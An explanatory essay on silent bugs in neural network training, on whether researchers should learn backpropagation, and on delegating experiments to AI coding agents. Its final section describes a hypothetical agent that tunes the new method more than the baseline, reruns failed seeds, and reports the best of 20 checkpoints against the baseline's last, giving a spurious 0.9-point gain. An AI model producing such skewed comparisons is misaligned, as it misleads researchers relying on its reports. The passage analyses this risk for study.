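A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?* found the bug by noticing identical samples in every eight batches. It became widely known in April 2021 through Tanel Pärnamaa, who had fixed it once before, ran into it again, and got better results after removing it. He then downloaded over 100,000 public projects that use PyTorch and kept those that define their own dataset, draw NumPy random numbers in several workers, and are simple enough to analyse automatically. More than 95% of the projects that met these conditions had the bug, and he also found it in an official PyTorch tutorial and in code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The damage ranged from almost none to severe. The blog post *the quest for prng* reproduces Karpathy's comment that this was a "super common super subtle bug", but defends the behaviour as a feature. PyTorch's developers have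 since changed it.

**Wrongly averaged losses.** Gradient accumulation lets people train with batches that are too large for their GPU's memory. The program splits the batch into smaller ones, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients up and then updates the parameters once. The result should be the same as with the whole batch. A language model's loss is an average over the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it has to predict, and the small batches may contain different numbers of tokens. Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is

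$$\frac{10 \times 3 + 90 \times 1}{100} = 1.2$$

A program that averages the two averages gets 2 instead. The gradient is wrong in the same way, because each of the 10 tokens counts five times as much as it should and each of the 90 counts a little more than half as much as it should.

In October 2024 the developers of Unsloth, a library for adapting language models, publicized this fault in common training code, including the training program in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Runs with and without gradient accumulation gave different losses when they should have matched. A user who ran only one of the two had no second loss to compare. The fault also disappears when every small batch has the same number of tokens, so a test on texts of equal length would not have found it.

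**Frozen weights on Apple computers.** *The bug that taught me more about PyTorch* (Simon, 2025) describes a small network with an encoder layer and a decoder layer whose loss stopped falling too early. Simon had trained the same architecture many times with better results, so he assumed the mistake was in the settings. He spent days changing the learning rate, the layer sizes and the loss function, but this made no difference. He then compared the weights before and after a few updates and found that the decoder's had changed, while the encoder's were exactly the same.

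The encoder had gradients, some larger than two million, and plain gradient descent changed its weights, but the Adam optimizer did not. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares. For the encoder, the average of the squares was 0, which is impossible if the gradients are not 0. The cause was a bug in PyTorch's code for Apple GPUs. When an array's elements were not contiguous in memory, two operations that Adam uses wrote their results to a temporary location instead of the array. The encoder's weights had this layout because Simon had created them by transposing the decoder's weights. PyTorch 2.4 fixed the two operations, but Simon reports that the functions that fill arrays with random numbers still have the same bug in PyTorch 2.10 on versions of macOS before 15.

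Simon could find this fault because the model was small enough to inspect every weight and because earlier runs had shown what to expect. In a new architecture, an early plateau might have looked like the best the network could do.

### Comparing the gradient with a numerical estimate

Some checks don't depend on earlier results. The oldest is a more careful version of the nudging test from the one-neuron example. It moves a parameter $x$ a small distance $h$ in both directions and measures the slope of the loss $f$ between the two points:

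$$\frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h}$$

Nudging in both directions cancels the largest part of the error from the function's curvature. For the neuron with a weight of 2 and $h = 0.01$, the one-sided estimate is 0.09218 and the two-sided estimate is 0.0924782, while the true gradient is 0.0924780. A smaller $h$ improves the estimate only up to a point, because the computer rounds both losses, and when they are nearly equal, the rounding errors make up a large part of their difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, an $h$ of 0.00001 can already put this estimate off by more than 1%, so programmers run the check in 64-bit arithmetic. The check needs two runs of the network for each parameter, so it suits small networks or a sample of the parameters.

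Gwardys tested several tools on 20 small programs with typical silent bugs, including a hand-written backward pass that was missing a factor. Only the tool with a numerical gradient check flagged that program. But the wrongly averaged loss would pass this check, as the clipped DQN loss did.

Karpathy also recommends using gradients to check which inputs affect which outputs. A programmer who confuses two ways of rearranging an array can mix information between the examples in a batch. The network will usually still train, because it learns to ignore the other examples. To catch this, Karpathy sets the loss to the sum of the outputs for one example and checks that only that example's input gets a gradient. Gwardys instead replaces one example in a batch and checks whether the outputs for the others change. This check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. The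 code repeated a list in the wrong order, so information about one image reached parts of another. The raw outputs for an image, which had an average size of 0.21, differed by up to 0.01 depending on whether the model processed the image alone or in a batch of four. According to Gwardys, this kind of bug doesn't show in the loss or accuracy curves.

### Checking the loss before training

An untrained classifier should have no preference among the classes. With ten classes, it should give each one a probability of about 0.1. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the initial loss should be

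$$-\ln\frac{1}{10} = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

A starting loss much higher than expected means that the network begins training confident in arbitrary answers, often because the initial weights of the last layer are too large. The first part of training then goes into unlearning this confidence. The check takes one forward pass, but it can't detect wrong labels, because a network that gives every class the same probability has the same loss whatever the labels are. It can also flag code that works. Gwardys found that two standard image models in the torchvision library start at two to six times the expected loss when configured for ten classes, and classified this as a questionable default.

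For a pretrained model, the expected starting loss comes from a correct run. Wen and colleagues describe a conversion program that swapped the rows and columns of some matrices in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the 12.2 that uniform guessing among 200,000 tokens would give. But the loss fell normally during training, and the run passed checks that tested only whether training was stable.

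### Overfitting one batch

Karpathy also trains the network on a few examples, sometimes only two, until the loss is as low as possible. A network with enough capacity should memorize them. If it doesn't, there is a bug, and he doesn't continue until he has found it. The test is quick and covers the forward pass, the loss, the gradient and the weight update together.

Gwardys tested how well overfitting one batch catches silent bugs by inserting 17 kinds of them into 103 working models. A tool counted as catching a bug only if it failed the faulty model and passed the original. Overfitting one batch caught 24% of 1,411 faulty models, and 22% in a repetition with 191 other models. It caught nearly all cases in which the gradients were not valid numbers and 89% of those with a learning rate of 0. But it caught none of the 101 models in which Gwardys cut the backward pass in the middle of the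 network, because the later layers could learn the batch without the earlier ones. Gwardys required the loss to fall by only 10% within 100 steps, far less than Karpathy asks for, so a stricter version might catch more bugs.

The table applies the three checks to the silent faults described above. A "yes" means that the fault would probably pass the check unnoticed.

| Fault | Passes gradient check? | Passes initial-loss check? | Passes one-batch check? | What would expose it |
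|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored images with old labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Looking at images and labels just before they enter the network |
| Repeated random numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Printing the random numbers from several workers |
| Wrongly averaged losses | Yes | Yes, if untrained | Yes | Repeating the update with one large batch |
| Frozen encoder weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the loss must reach its minimum | Comparing the weights before and after an update |

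The checks test whether a network can learn what the program gives it, but in the first three cases the program gave it something the user did not intend. This is why Karpathy stresses looking at the data immediately before it enters the network, which he says has saved him countless times.

Programmers can automate some of the other checks too. Gwardys's tool runs 18 checks, including those described here, typically in about a second. It found 78% of the bugs inserted into models that were not used to develop it. Gwardys chose those bugs, though, and the tool often can't detect real ones. Of the 28 Stack Overflow cases, only three were silent bugs that a test of the model could find, and the tool flagged all three. It also gave no warning about a sigmoid network with vanishing gradients, which differed by a factor of 1,000 between the first and last layers.

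### Automated checks during training

Some faults only appear in a full training run. The language model BLOOM-176B was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. During training, an optimizer from the DeepSpeed library clipped some gradients on only one GPU in each group. As a result, copies of certain layers that should have stayed identical across the group's GPUs drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after 10 days, while investigating another error.

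Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find such faults earlier. It checks invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout any correct run. For example, an update must change the model's parameters, and copies of a layer on different GPUs must match. TrainCheck derives the rules from trusted programs, such as official tutorials. It records what these programs do, proposes rules of five general kinds, keeps those that fit the records and works out when each one applies. Jiang and colleagues selected about 100 of roughly 3,000 rules to check during training.

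In a test on 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18, including the BLOOM error and a case of data workers with identical seeds. It detected each within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient size found two of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one stopped training too early because of a wrong step count, and the other corrupted a saved model. TrainCheck also helped to diagnose six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries.

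When TrainCheck had five or six example programs to learn from, under 2% of its rules raised false alarms on correct programs. Users still have to interpret the alarms. In one real case, 52 of the 100 violations it reported were related to the bug. Coverage also depends on the examples. With five randomly chosen tutorials, the detection rate was 76%, partly because few tutorials use specialized features. TrainCheck stores only a fingerprint of each array, so it can't check whether the numbers are too large or too small, which makes it poorly suited to detecting saturated neurons and exploding gradients.

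Other researchers compare a program with an independent version of the same calculation. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks a program that spreads training over many machines against the model's logical specification. Plumbline, a system from Wen and colleagues at Amazon, tests the training of newly released language models by comparing each part with its own reference, such as the official text format or the model's original code. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems with five models in three frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. Comparisons with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks for following the recipe and training stably.

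One problem resembled Karpathy's mirrored images. The training data for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was not learning when to stop. The rest of each conversation still counted toward the loss, which fell as usual. Plumbline found such errors by comparing every row of the data with one built from the official format. This method requires a reference that doesn't share the fault. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Plumbline had no second implementation to compare the layers with, so it gave no verdict on them.

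## The argument that researchers should understand backpropagation, and the replies

Students in CS231n, a Stanford course on deep learning for computer vision that Karpathy had helped to teach, had to write backward passes by hand in NumPy. Some asked why, when frameworks such as TensorFlow did it for them. Karpathy answered in a 2016 post, *Yes you should understand backprop*, that backpropagation is a leaky abstraction. Three years later, in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, he referred back to this post and wrote that the real situation was much worse, because the other parts of training leak too. Adding batch normalization, for example, doesn't automatically make a network learn faster.

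The case for learning backpropagation rests on four claims:

1. Frameworks hide the gradient calculation, and the hidden part causes training failures.
2. Users who see only their own program and its loss can't work out the cause.
3. Users who know how backpropagation works can work it out.
4. This knowledge is worth the time it takes to acquire.

Karpathy's broader warning in 2019 makes the claim about time harder to defend. If every part of training can fail silently, a researcher with limited time needs a reason to study gradients rather than, say, data loading.

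### Leaks that better defaults have closed

Saturated sigmoids, dead ReLU units and exploding gradients show that gradient problems hidden by a framework can stop a network from learning, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

One reply is that a neural network is an unusually sound abstraction. Many older methods for compressing data into a few numbers require the user to choose a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are, and understand its effect. With an autoencoder, the user trains a network to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, whose values are the compressed data. The user can change the layer sizes, the activation function or the connections and train again without knowing how automatic differentiation works. A programmer with basic algebra can learn this in a few days.

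The reply is right about automatic differentiation, since hardly any user needs to know how PyTorch stores its record of the forward pass. But users can't change every part as freely as the reply suggests. If someone replaces ReLU with the sigmoid in ten hidden layers, PyTorch gives no error message, but the gradient may shrink almost to zero before it reaches the first layer.

The reply is stronger for standard networks, because developers have built remedies for the common failures into the components. The starting weights are one example. Suppose a layer has $n$ inputs with a mean square of $q$, and its weights start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance $v$. The mean square of the neuron's sum is then

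$$n \, v \, q$$

If a layer has 100 inputs and its starting weights have a variance of 1, the weighted sums are typically ten times as large as the inputs, and many sigmoids start out saturated. A variance of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, keeps the sums about as large as the inputs. Frameworks scale the starting weights to the size of the layer, so users get reasonable values without doing this calculation.

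Batch normalization subtracts the batch's average from a neuron's sums, divides them by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a neuron's sums are all near 10, normalization moves them to around 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. If a ReLU unit's sums are all negative, normalization makes some of them positive, so the unit gets a gradient again unless the learned shift is strongly negative.

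A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. For a layer that computes $f(x)$, the result and its derivative are

$$y = x + f(x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dx} = 1 + f'(x)$$

If $f'(x)$ is 0.01 in each of ten layers, the backward signal shrinks by a factor of $10^{20}$ in a plain network but grows by a factor of $1.01^{10}$, or about 1.1, with residual connections. A ready-made Huber loss similarly remedies the mistake in the DQN implementation, because the user no longer has to decide where to put the clip.

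Users benefit from these remedies without learning why they work, but somebody had to understand gradients to design them. Pascanu and colleagues, for example, proposed norm clipping after working out how gradients multiply over time steps, and PyTorch users can now apply it with one function call. This is a reason for some people in the field to know backpropagation, but it doesn't show that everyone should.

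The defaults also work best in the architectures that most people use. PyTorch draws the starting weights of an ordinary linear layer with $n$ inputs from a distribution with variance $1/(3n)$. ReLU sets about half the sums to 0, so keeping the signal the same size requires a variance of $2/n$. In a plain stack of equally wide ReLU layers, PyTorch's default makes the gradient shrink by a factor of about 2.4 per layer at the start of training, or about 60 million over 20 layers. Normalization or residual connections prevent this, so users of standard networks never notice the problem, but a researcher who removes both for an experiment may notice it.

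Karpathy relies on defaults himself. He advises people to start by copying the simplest well-performing architecture from the most closely related paper, and to use the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0003 because Adam tolerates poor settings. However, he distrusts the default schedules that lower the learning rate during training, because they usually count passes through the data. Code for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training pictures, might divide the learning rate by 10 after 30 passes, or about 38 million pictures. On a dataset of 10,000 pictures, the same code lowers the rate after only 300,000, and training may stall before the network has learned much. The loss curve flattens, as it does with a saturated neuron, but here the gradients are fine and knowing how to derive them doesn't help.

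### Reading a gradient of zero

The claim that users can't diagnose these failures from outside depends on what counts as outside. The loss curve alone is rarely enough, but users can print the gradients, as OpenAI advises, without knowing how to derive them. They can also run automated checks, although TrainCheck and Gwardys's tool are weak on some of the failures the argument is about.

A printed gradient still needs interpretation. As in the one-neuron example, the gradient of a weight is the product of $dL/da$, $da/dz$ and the input $x$, and the gradient of the bias is the product of the first two. If the weight's gradient is 0, at least one of its three factors is 0. The table shows what each case means when only that factor is 0.

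| Factor that is 0 | Typical cause | Gradient of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| $dL/da$ | Clamped loss, an output that is already correct, or a dead unit further on | 0 |
| $da/dz$ | Saturated sigmoid or inactive ReLU unit | 0 |
| $x$ | Dead unit in the previous layer, or an empty input | Not 0 |

A user who knows the two formulas can therefore check the bias's gradient. If it is not 0, the neuron and the loss are working and the problem is in the neuron's input. If it is 0, the user can have PyTorch keep the gradient at the neuron's output to tell the other two cases apart. A user who doesn't know the formulas sees the same zeros and has to try one change after another. This is a good reason to think that knowing the formulas can help with diagnosis, at least when the gradient is the problem. It doesn't show that people who have derived gradients remember the formulas and use them when a network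 fails.

### Whether people who derive gradients debug better

Teachers often say that researchers should understand backpropagation. The CS231n notes, reproduced on the page *Cs231n Backpropagation*, describe this understanding as critical for developing, designing and debugging neural networks. Rudzicz tells students that it is essential for debugging training.

No study seems to have tested this argument by comparing people who have derived gradients with people who haven't. Reddi (2026), in *TinyTorch*, comes closest to planning one. TinyTorch is a 20-module course in which students build the core of PyTorch in Python, including automatic differentiation, and then use their code to recreate well-known networks, from the 1958 perceptron to modern language models. Reddi argues that people who only use frameworks can train models but can't debug memory failures. The course's effect still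 needs testing in classrooms, according to Reddi, and the planned studies would compare building from scratch with starting from applications and measure how well debugging skill carries over. Jia (2026), in *Building a Neural Network from Scratch*, similarly argues that high-level libraries widen the gap between using networks and understanding them, and offers a hand-written framework as a teaching tool. Jia tests whether the framework classifies data correctly, but not whether anyone learns from it.

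Writing a correct backward pass doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Understanding Higher Order Local Gradient Computation for Backpropagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a blogger describes getting through CS231n's second assignment largely by keeping track of array dimensions. For some of the harder gradients, he tried several ideas until one passed the numerical check, and sometimes he wasn't sure why his code worked. The assignment gave him a start, and he wrote the post to understand the calculation properly.

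Rudzicz's notes contain an accidental example of a different limit. They derive the gradients of a small network and then compare five of them with numerical estimates. The derived values run from 0.006 to 0.044, but every estimate is exactly 0. The derivation is correct, but the check has a bug. The function that recomputes the loss accepts the slightly changed weight but never passes it to the network, so both losses are identical and their difference is 0. According to the notes, large discrepancies mean a bug in backpropagation or numerical problems, and neither applies here. Someone who knows what a slope is could spot the mistake by stopping to think about the printed numbers, since five zeros would mean that the network ignores all five weights. One slip in teaching material proves little about the value of understanding backpropagation, but it does show that a person can derive a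 gradient correctly and still miss an ordinary programming error a few lines later.

Researchers could answer much of the question by randomly assigning students either to derive gradients by hand or to spend the same hours practising with a framework, then giving both groups programs with planted faults to find. Some of the faults would have to be unrelated to gradients, because many real ones are. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim rests on teachers' experience and on arguments like the one about the zero gradient.

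### What the knowledge costs

The programmer Jeff Atwood replied to Spolsky in *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, a post on his blog Coding Horror. He thinks virtually all good abstractions leak, so what matters is whether programmers are better off with a particular one than without it. His example is LINQ to SQL, which lets programmers write database queries in their ordinary programming language. Fetching 48 recent questions from the Stack Overflow website took 827 milliseconds because the tool requested every column of the table. Fetching only the 48 identifiers took 260 milliseconds, and then retrieving the questions one by one took 3 milliseconds each, so this seemingly clumsy method took 404 milliseconds in total. Atwood still planned to keep using the tool and to write SQL by hand where measurements justified it.

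This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon frameworks because they leak, but Karpathy never proposed that. Atwood also concedes that a programmer has to know what the database is doing to understand or fix a program's performance. He also had an advantage over most people who train networks, because he could time both queries and see which was faster.

The effort required depends heavily on whether people derive gradients once, to learn how they behave, or routinely, for every new model. The CS231n teachers themselves reject the routine version. In *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025) call deriving a whole network's gradient on paper a "(Bad) Idea" because it takes a lot of matrix calculus, is not feasible for very complex models, and has to be redone whenever the loss changes. Nerrise (2026) gives the same objections in a CS231n teaching session,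 *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, and then works through the gradients of one small network by hand with the students.

What students need to remember from this is fairly little. Nerrise's first example is the function $f = (x+y)\,z$ at $x=-2$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$, where $f$ is −12 and the derivatives for $x$, $y$ and $z$ are −4, −4 and 3. Four rules cover this function and much of what happens in larger networks:

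- An addition passes its gradient on unchanged to both inputs.
- A multiplication gives each input the gradient times the other input.
- A maximum passes the gradient only to the larger input.
- If a program uses a value in several places, the gradients from those places add up.

These rules explain several practical problems. By the multiplication rule, a weight whose input is 1,000 gets a gradient 1,000 times as large as that of a weight in the same neuron whose input is 1, so inputs on very different scales make training difficult. The maximum rule explains inactive ReLU units, since ReLU is the maximum of 0 and the neuron's sum.

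Many university courses still require the exercise once and then move on to a framework. In 2018, one CS231n assignment covered both hand-written backpropagation and practice with TensorFlow or PyTorch. In CS231n's *Assignment 2* (2025), students still write backpropagation code for normalization, dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training) and convolutional networks, then train a network in PyTorch. The question on recurrent networks now uses PyTorch. Students at the University of Washington also write backpropagation code. Northeastern University's *Assignment 2* (2025) has students build a two-layer network that classifies the sentiment of tweets, using only NumPy and showing their derivations. At the University of British Columbia, Sigal (2026) has students rewrite PyTorch layers in NumPy, and UC Berkeley's *Midterm Exam* (2026) includes a 30-point question on backpropagation.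 These courses were not chosen as a representative sample, but they show that some instructors still require students to learn backpropagation nearly a decade after the students' objection.

Teachers also limit how much students do by hand. *Deeper Learning By Doing* (2021), an account of a machine learning course, describes programming algorithms from scratch as useful for students who want to try out their own ideas, but inefficient and error-prone. Students in that course first see a simple classifier with hand-written training code and then the same classifier in PyTorch.

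CS231n has only three assignments, according to Stanford's *Assignments*, and hand-written gradients take up part of them. For someone who designs new losses or architectures, a few weeks of part-time work is worthwhile even if the knowledge helps with only one or two failures. The case is weaker for someone who adapts standard models to new data. Faults in that work more often come from the data and labels, and spending the same hours looking at examples might find more of them. Karpathy's recipe begins with hours of scanning thousands of examples, before he writes any network code. The evidence therefore supports a short, one-time exercise for people who change the parts that affect gradients, but not the stronger claim that everyone in the field needs it.

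Teachers have also changed which parts students write themselves and which they take from a library. In CS336, a Stanford course on building language models, students program the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the model and the optimizer, but may use PyTorch to compute the gradients. The course now limits AI use similarly. In spring 2026, students could ask a language model about concepts or low-level programming details, but could not have it solve the assignments. The teachers also urged students to turn off AI autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. They had found that it made engaging deeply with the material much harder, though they gave no measurements.

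## How delegating an experiment to an AI agent compares with hiding the gradient

Students in CS336 may use PyTorch to compute gradients, but they may not have a language model do their assignments. PyTorch works from a complete forward calculation that the user supplies, while a coding agent has to fill in whatever the user's request leaves out.

### From the request to the reported number

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new learning-rate schedule and sends an agent this request: "Compare the new schedule with our baseline on this image dataset. Train each for 20 passes through the data and report the test accuracy." Many researchers would send a colleague the same request. It specifies the two methods, the dataset, the length of training and the measure of success.

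The agent starts making choices when it writes the code. The program needs a starting learning rate for each method, but the request doesn't specify how much tuning each one should get. If the agent tries ten values for the new schedule and copies the baseline's value from an old settings file, the new schedule has an advantage unrelated to the idea. The agent also chooses how to crop and mirror the training images, and how many to hold back for validation (comparing settings without touching the test set).

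If one of the two programs runs out of GPU memory, the agent can halve the batch size and start again. This finishes the job, but the two methods no longer train under the same conditions. If a run fails with invalid numbers, the agent can repeat it with new random starting weights, and the comparison then omits the failure.

After each pass, the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network's parameters. Each method has 20 checkpoints, so 20 numbers could count as its "test accuracy". The agent picks one for each method and reports, say, 93.9% for the new schedule and 93.0% for the baseline. The researcher can read all these choices in the code and logs, but nothing distinguishes them from the hundreds of lines that carry out what the researcher asked for.

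### A gain of 0.9 points from nothing

The choice of checkpoint alone can produce this result. Suppose the new schedule is worthless and both methods have a true accuracy of 93%. The measured accuracy of each checkpoint varies around this value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The agent's evaluation code contains these lines:

```python
new_accs  = [test_accuracy(c) for c in new_checkpoints]
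base_accs = [test_accuracy(c) for c in base_checkpoints]

print("new schedule:", max(new_accs))     # best of 20
print("baseline:", base_accs[-1])         # last of 20
```

The baseline's last checkpoint scores 93 on average. The best of the new schedule's 20 scores more, because picking the highest of several noisy numbers also picks the luckiest noise. If the checkpoints vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the chance that all 20 stay below some value is the chance for one of them, raised to the power of 20. The average of the highest value then works out at 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

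$$93 + 1.87 \times 0.5 \approx 93.9$$

The new schedule therefore appears to gain about 0.9 points without being any better. The baseline comes out ahead only if its one checkpoint beats the other 20, which happens in one of 21 experiments on average, because all 21 scores come from the same distribution.

Repeating the experiment with different random seeds, the usual protection against noise, makes the false result more convincing. Over five runs, the average gain is still 0.9 points with a standard error of only 0.25, so the gain looks too large to be chance.

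Real checkpoints are correlated because each one develops out of the last. If their deviations had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain would fall to about 0.66 points. Early checkpoints are also usually worse than late ones, so fewer of them are likely to score highest. An estimate of 0.9 points is therefore high for 20 checkpoints, but many published improvements are not much larger than 0.66 points.

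Neither of the two `print` lines would look wrong on its own. The program is wrong to use a different rule for each method and to choose a checkpoint by its test score. A fair program would choose each method's checkpoint on the validation images and then measure it once on the test images. The gradient check, the initial-loss check and the one-batch check would all pass, because both networks train correctly. The researcher could expose the fault by running the baseline as both methods, since a 0.9-point gap between identical methods would point to a problem in the comparison.

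### Open choices that tests don't cover

Researchers might hope that an agent's own tests would catch such things. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) measures how often tests written by language models cover a choice that the request left open. The study uses 40 short programming tasks adapted from a public set of Python exercises, each with one such choice. For example, one task asks for the volume of a sphere from its radius without specifying what should happen if the radius is negative. Each task has two reference programs that are meant to differ only in that choice.

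Three models wrote five sets of tests for each task, 600 sets in all. In 42.7% of them, no test passed on one reference program and failed on the other, so passing the tests did not show which option the program implemented. The share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across models.

Reviews did worse. Mitsui gave a model the task, the tests and the finished program, and asked where the program might differ from what the user intended. The model identified the choice the request had left open in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the request instead of the program, it identified that choice in all 30, but typically in a list of seven possible ambiguities, so someone still has to work out which ones matter.

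Mitsui proposes settling the choices a request leaves open before the agent writes the program. A model first lists these choices. For each one, it writes two throwaway programs that handle the choice differently and looks for an input on which their results differ. The user then picks the result they want. Mitsui calls the record of the choice, the input and the chosen result a decision pin. In the sphere example, a radius of −2 works because one program stops with an error and the other returns −33.51. Both programs return the same result for a radius of 3.5, so that input wouldn't help the user choose.

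To show whether a program reports the best checkpoint or the last, a test also needs accuracies that give different results under the two rules. With accuracies of 70, 71 and 72, the program reports 72 either way. With 70, 72 and 71, it reports 72 if it uses the best checkpoint and 71 if it uses the last.

With Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the procedure produced a pin that captured the intended choice in 85% and 90% of the tasks. When a new request included the pin, all 210 generated programs gave the chosen result on the pinned input. This is not very impressive by itself, because the model had seen the answer. On inputs that the pin didn't mention, pins did no better than a sentence that stated exactly which cases a rule covered. The practical advantage of a pin is that the user can also run it as a test.

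Vaguely worded rules caused the failures. In one case, a function had to accept decimal numbers, and a general rule required an error for invalid input. Given these two rules and ten others, both models wrote a function that rejected 3.5 as invalid. Mitsui then asked each model five times which rules conflicted, and neither named the right pair. Running the function on 3.5 exposed the conflict immediately.

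A model drafted these small functions, each with one open choice, so the result can't show how often an open choice distorts an experiment. But the functions are much simpler than a training program, and most of the choices still went unnoticed in review.

### How much researchers delegate

The best-known figures on AI-written code come from the companies that build the agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This counts only lines that went into production, which much research code never does. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic also reports that in engineering, people now supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method, so the agent settles most of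 what the request leaves open.

The share of lines written by AI doesn't show how much direction people gave or whether anyone read the result. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring delegation. It uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90%, and it was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that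 using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices customers pay. Running time is not the same as useful work, however, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the agents completed successfully, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

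Outside the laboratories, researchers seem to use AI agents most often for data analysis. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* describes an Anthropic analysis of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis made up 48.1% of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while developing ideas and hypotheses made up 2.1%.

All of these figures are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". One outside check appeared in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was developing its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible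 range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. From the figures, it is fairly safe to say that agents write most of the code at these two companies, but much less certain how many whole experiments researchers hand over to them.

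### Five differences

Automatic differentiation and coding agents both hide work from the user, but they differ in how their failures arise and who can find them.

| | Automatic differentiation | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Exact, because the user's program defines the gradient | Incomplete, because a request leaves choices open |
| Repeatability | The same program and inputs give the same gradient, apart from rounding | The same request can give different programs |
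| Check of correctness | A numerical estimate of the slope | No general check, only tests for particular behaviour |
| What it hides | One calculation | Potentially everything between the request and the number, though the user can read the code |
| Explaining and repairing its output | None, apart from error messages | Can explain, test and rewrite its code |

Without an exact specification, it is hard to say what counts as a fault. If PyTorch returns a gradient of 0.1 where the true value is 0.0925, that is a bug. But the request allows an agent to report the best of 20 checkpoints, so whether doing so is a mistake depends on what the researcher meant and on the standards of the field, neither of which was in the request.

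Mitsui cites Orchid on repeatability. In this benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks, two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two from different models on 57%. A researcher who keeps the finished program can still run the experiment again. The variation between programs matters more for finding faults. The repeated random numbers in PyTorch affected thousands of projects in the same way, so one forum user's discovery could help all of them, but no forum thread covers a fault in a program that an agent wrote for one experiment.

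However, agents are less random than one might expect. Richter and Papadakis found that a model often interprets an unclear request the same way each time it generates the program. If that interpretation is wrong, many researchers may get the same error, and asking the same agent for a second version won't reveal it.

The gradient check works because the gradient can be estimated from the loss without backpropagation, which gives an independent answer to compare with. A new experiment has no such answer, since there would be little reason to run it if the result were already known. Tests written by the same agent are a weak substitute, because model-written tests tend to check for the program's current behavior, even when that behavior is wrong.

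Agents have a clear advantage in repair. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen this year at several teams' regular sessions for helping researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. But Claude could see the crashes and could tell when it had fixed them, whereas a comparison that is unfair by 0.9 points has no obvious symptom and no clear sign that it has been corrected.

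### Abstraction or colleague

Spolsky expected code generators to leak like other abstractions. His example on Joel on Software is ASP.NET, a Microsoft tool for building websites. It let a programmer treat clicks on links and buttons the same way, although a link in HTML can't submit a form. ASP.NET hid this difference by generating a few lines of JavaScript for the link. If a visitor had switched JavaScript off, the page stopped working, and a programmer who didn't know about the hidden lines had no idea why. Spolsky thought such leaks explained the common advice to learn to do a job by hand before using a tool for it, since a programmer can work quickly for a long time and then lose two weeks to one leak.

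One objection to this comparison is that an agent is more like a colleague than an abstraction. ASP.NET always put the same kind of JavaScript behind a link, so a programmer could learn the mechanism once, but an agent has no fixed mechanism to learn. A professor gives a student instructions, asks questions and looks at the work before accepting a result, without studying the student's brain or writing the student's code.

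The objection is right about what researchers would need to learn. Knowing how a language model works inside wouldn't help anyone find the checkpoint mistake. The layer below the request is the experiment itself, including its data, its training and evaluation code, and the reasons for each choice. Knowledge of that layer is closer to what a supervisor knows than to what Spolsky's programmer had to learn about JavaScript.

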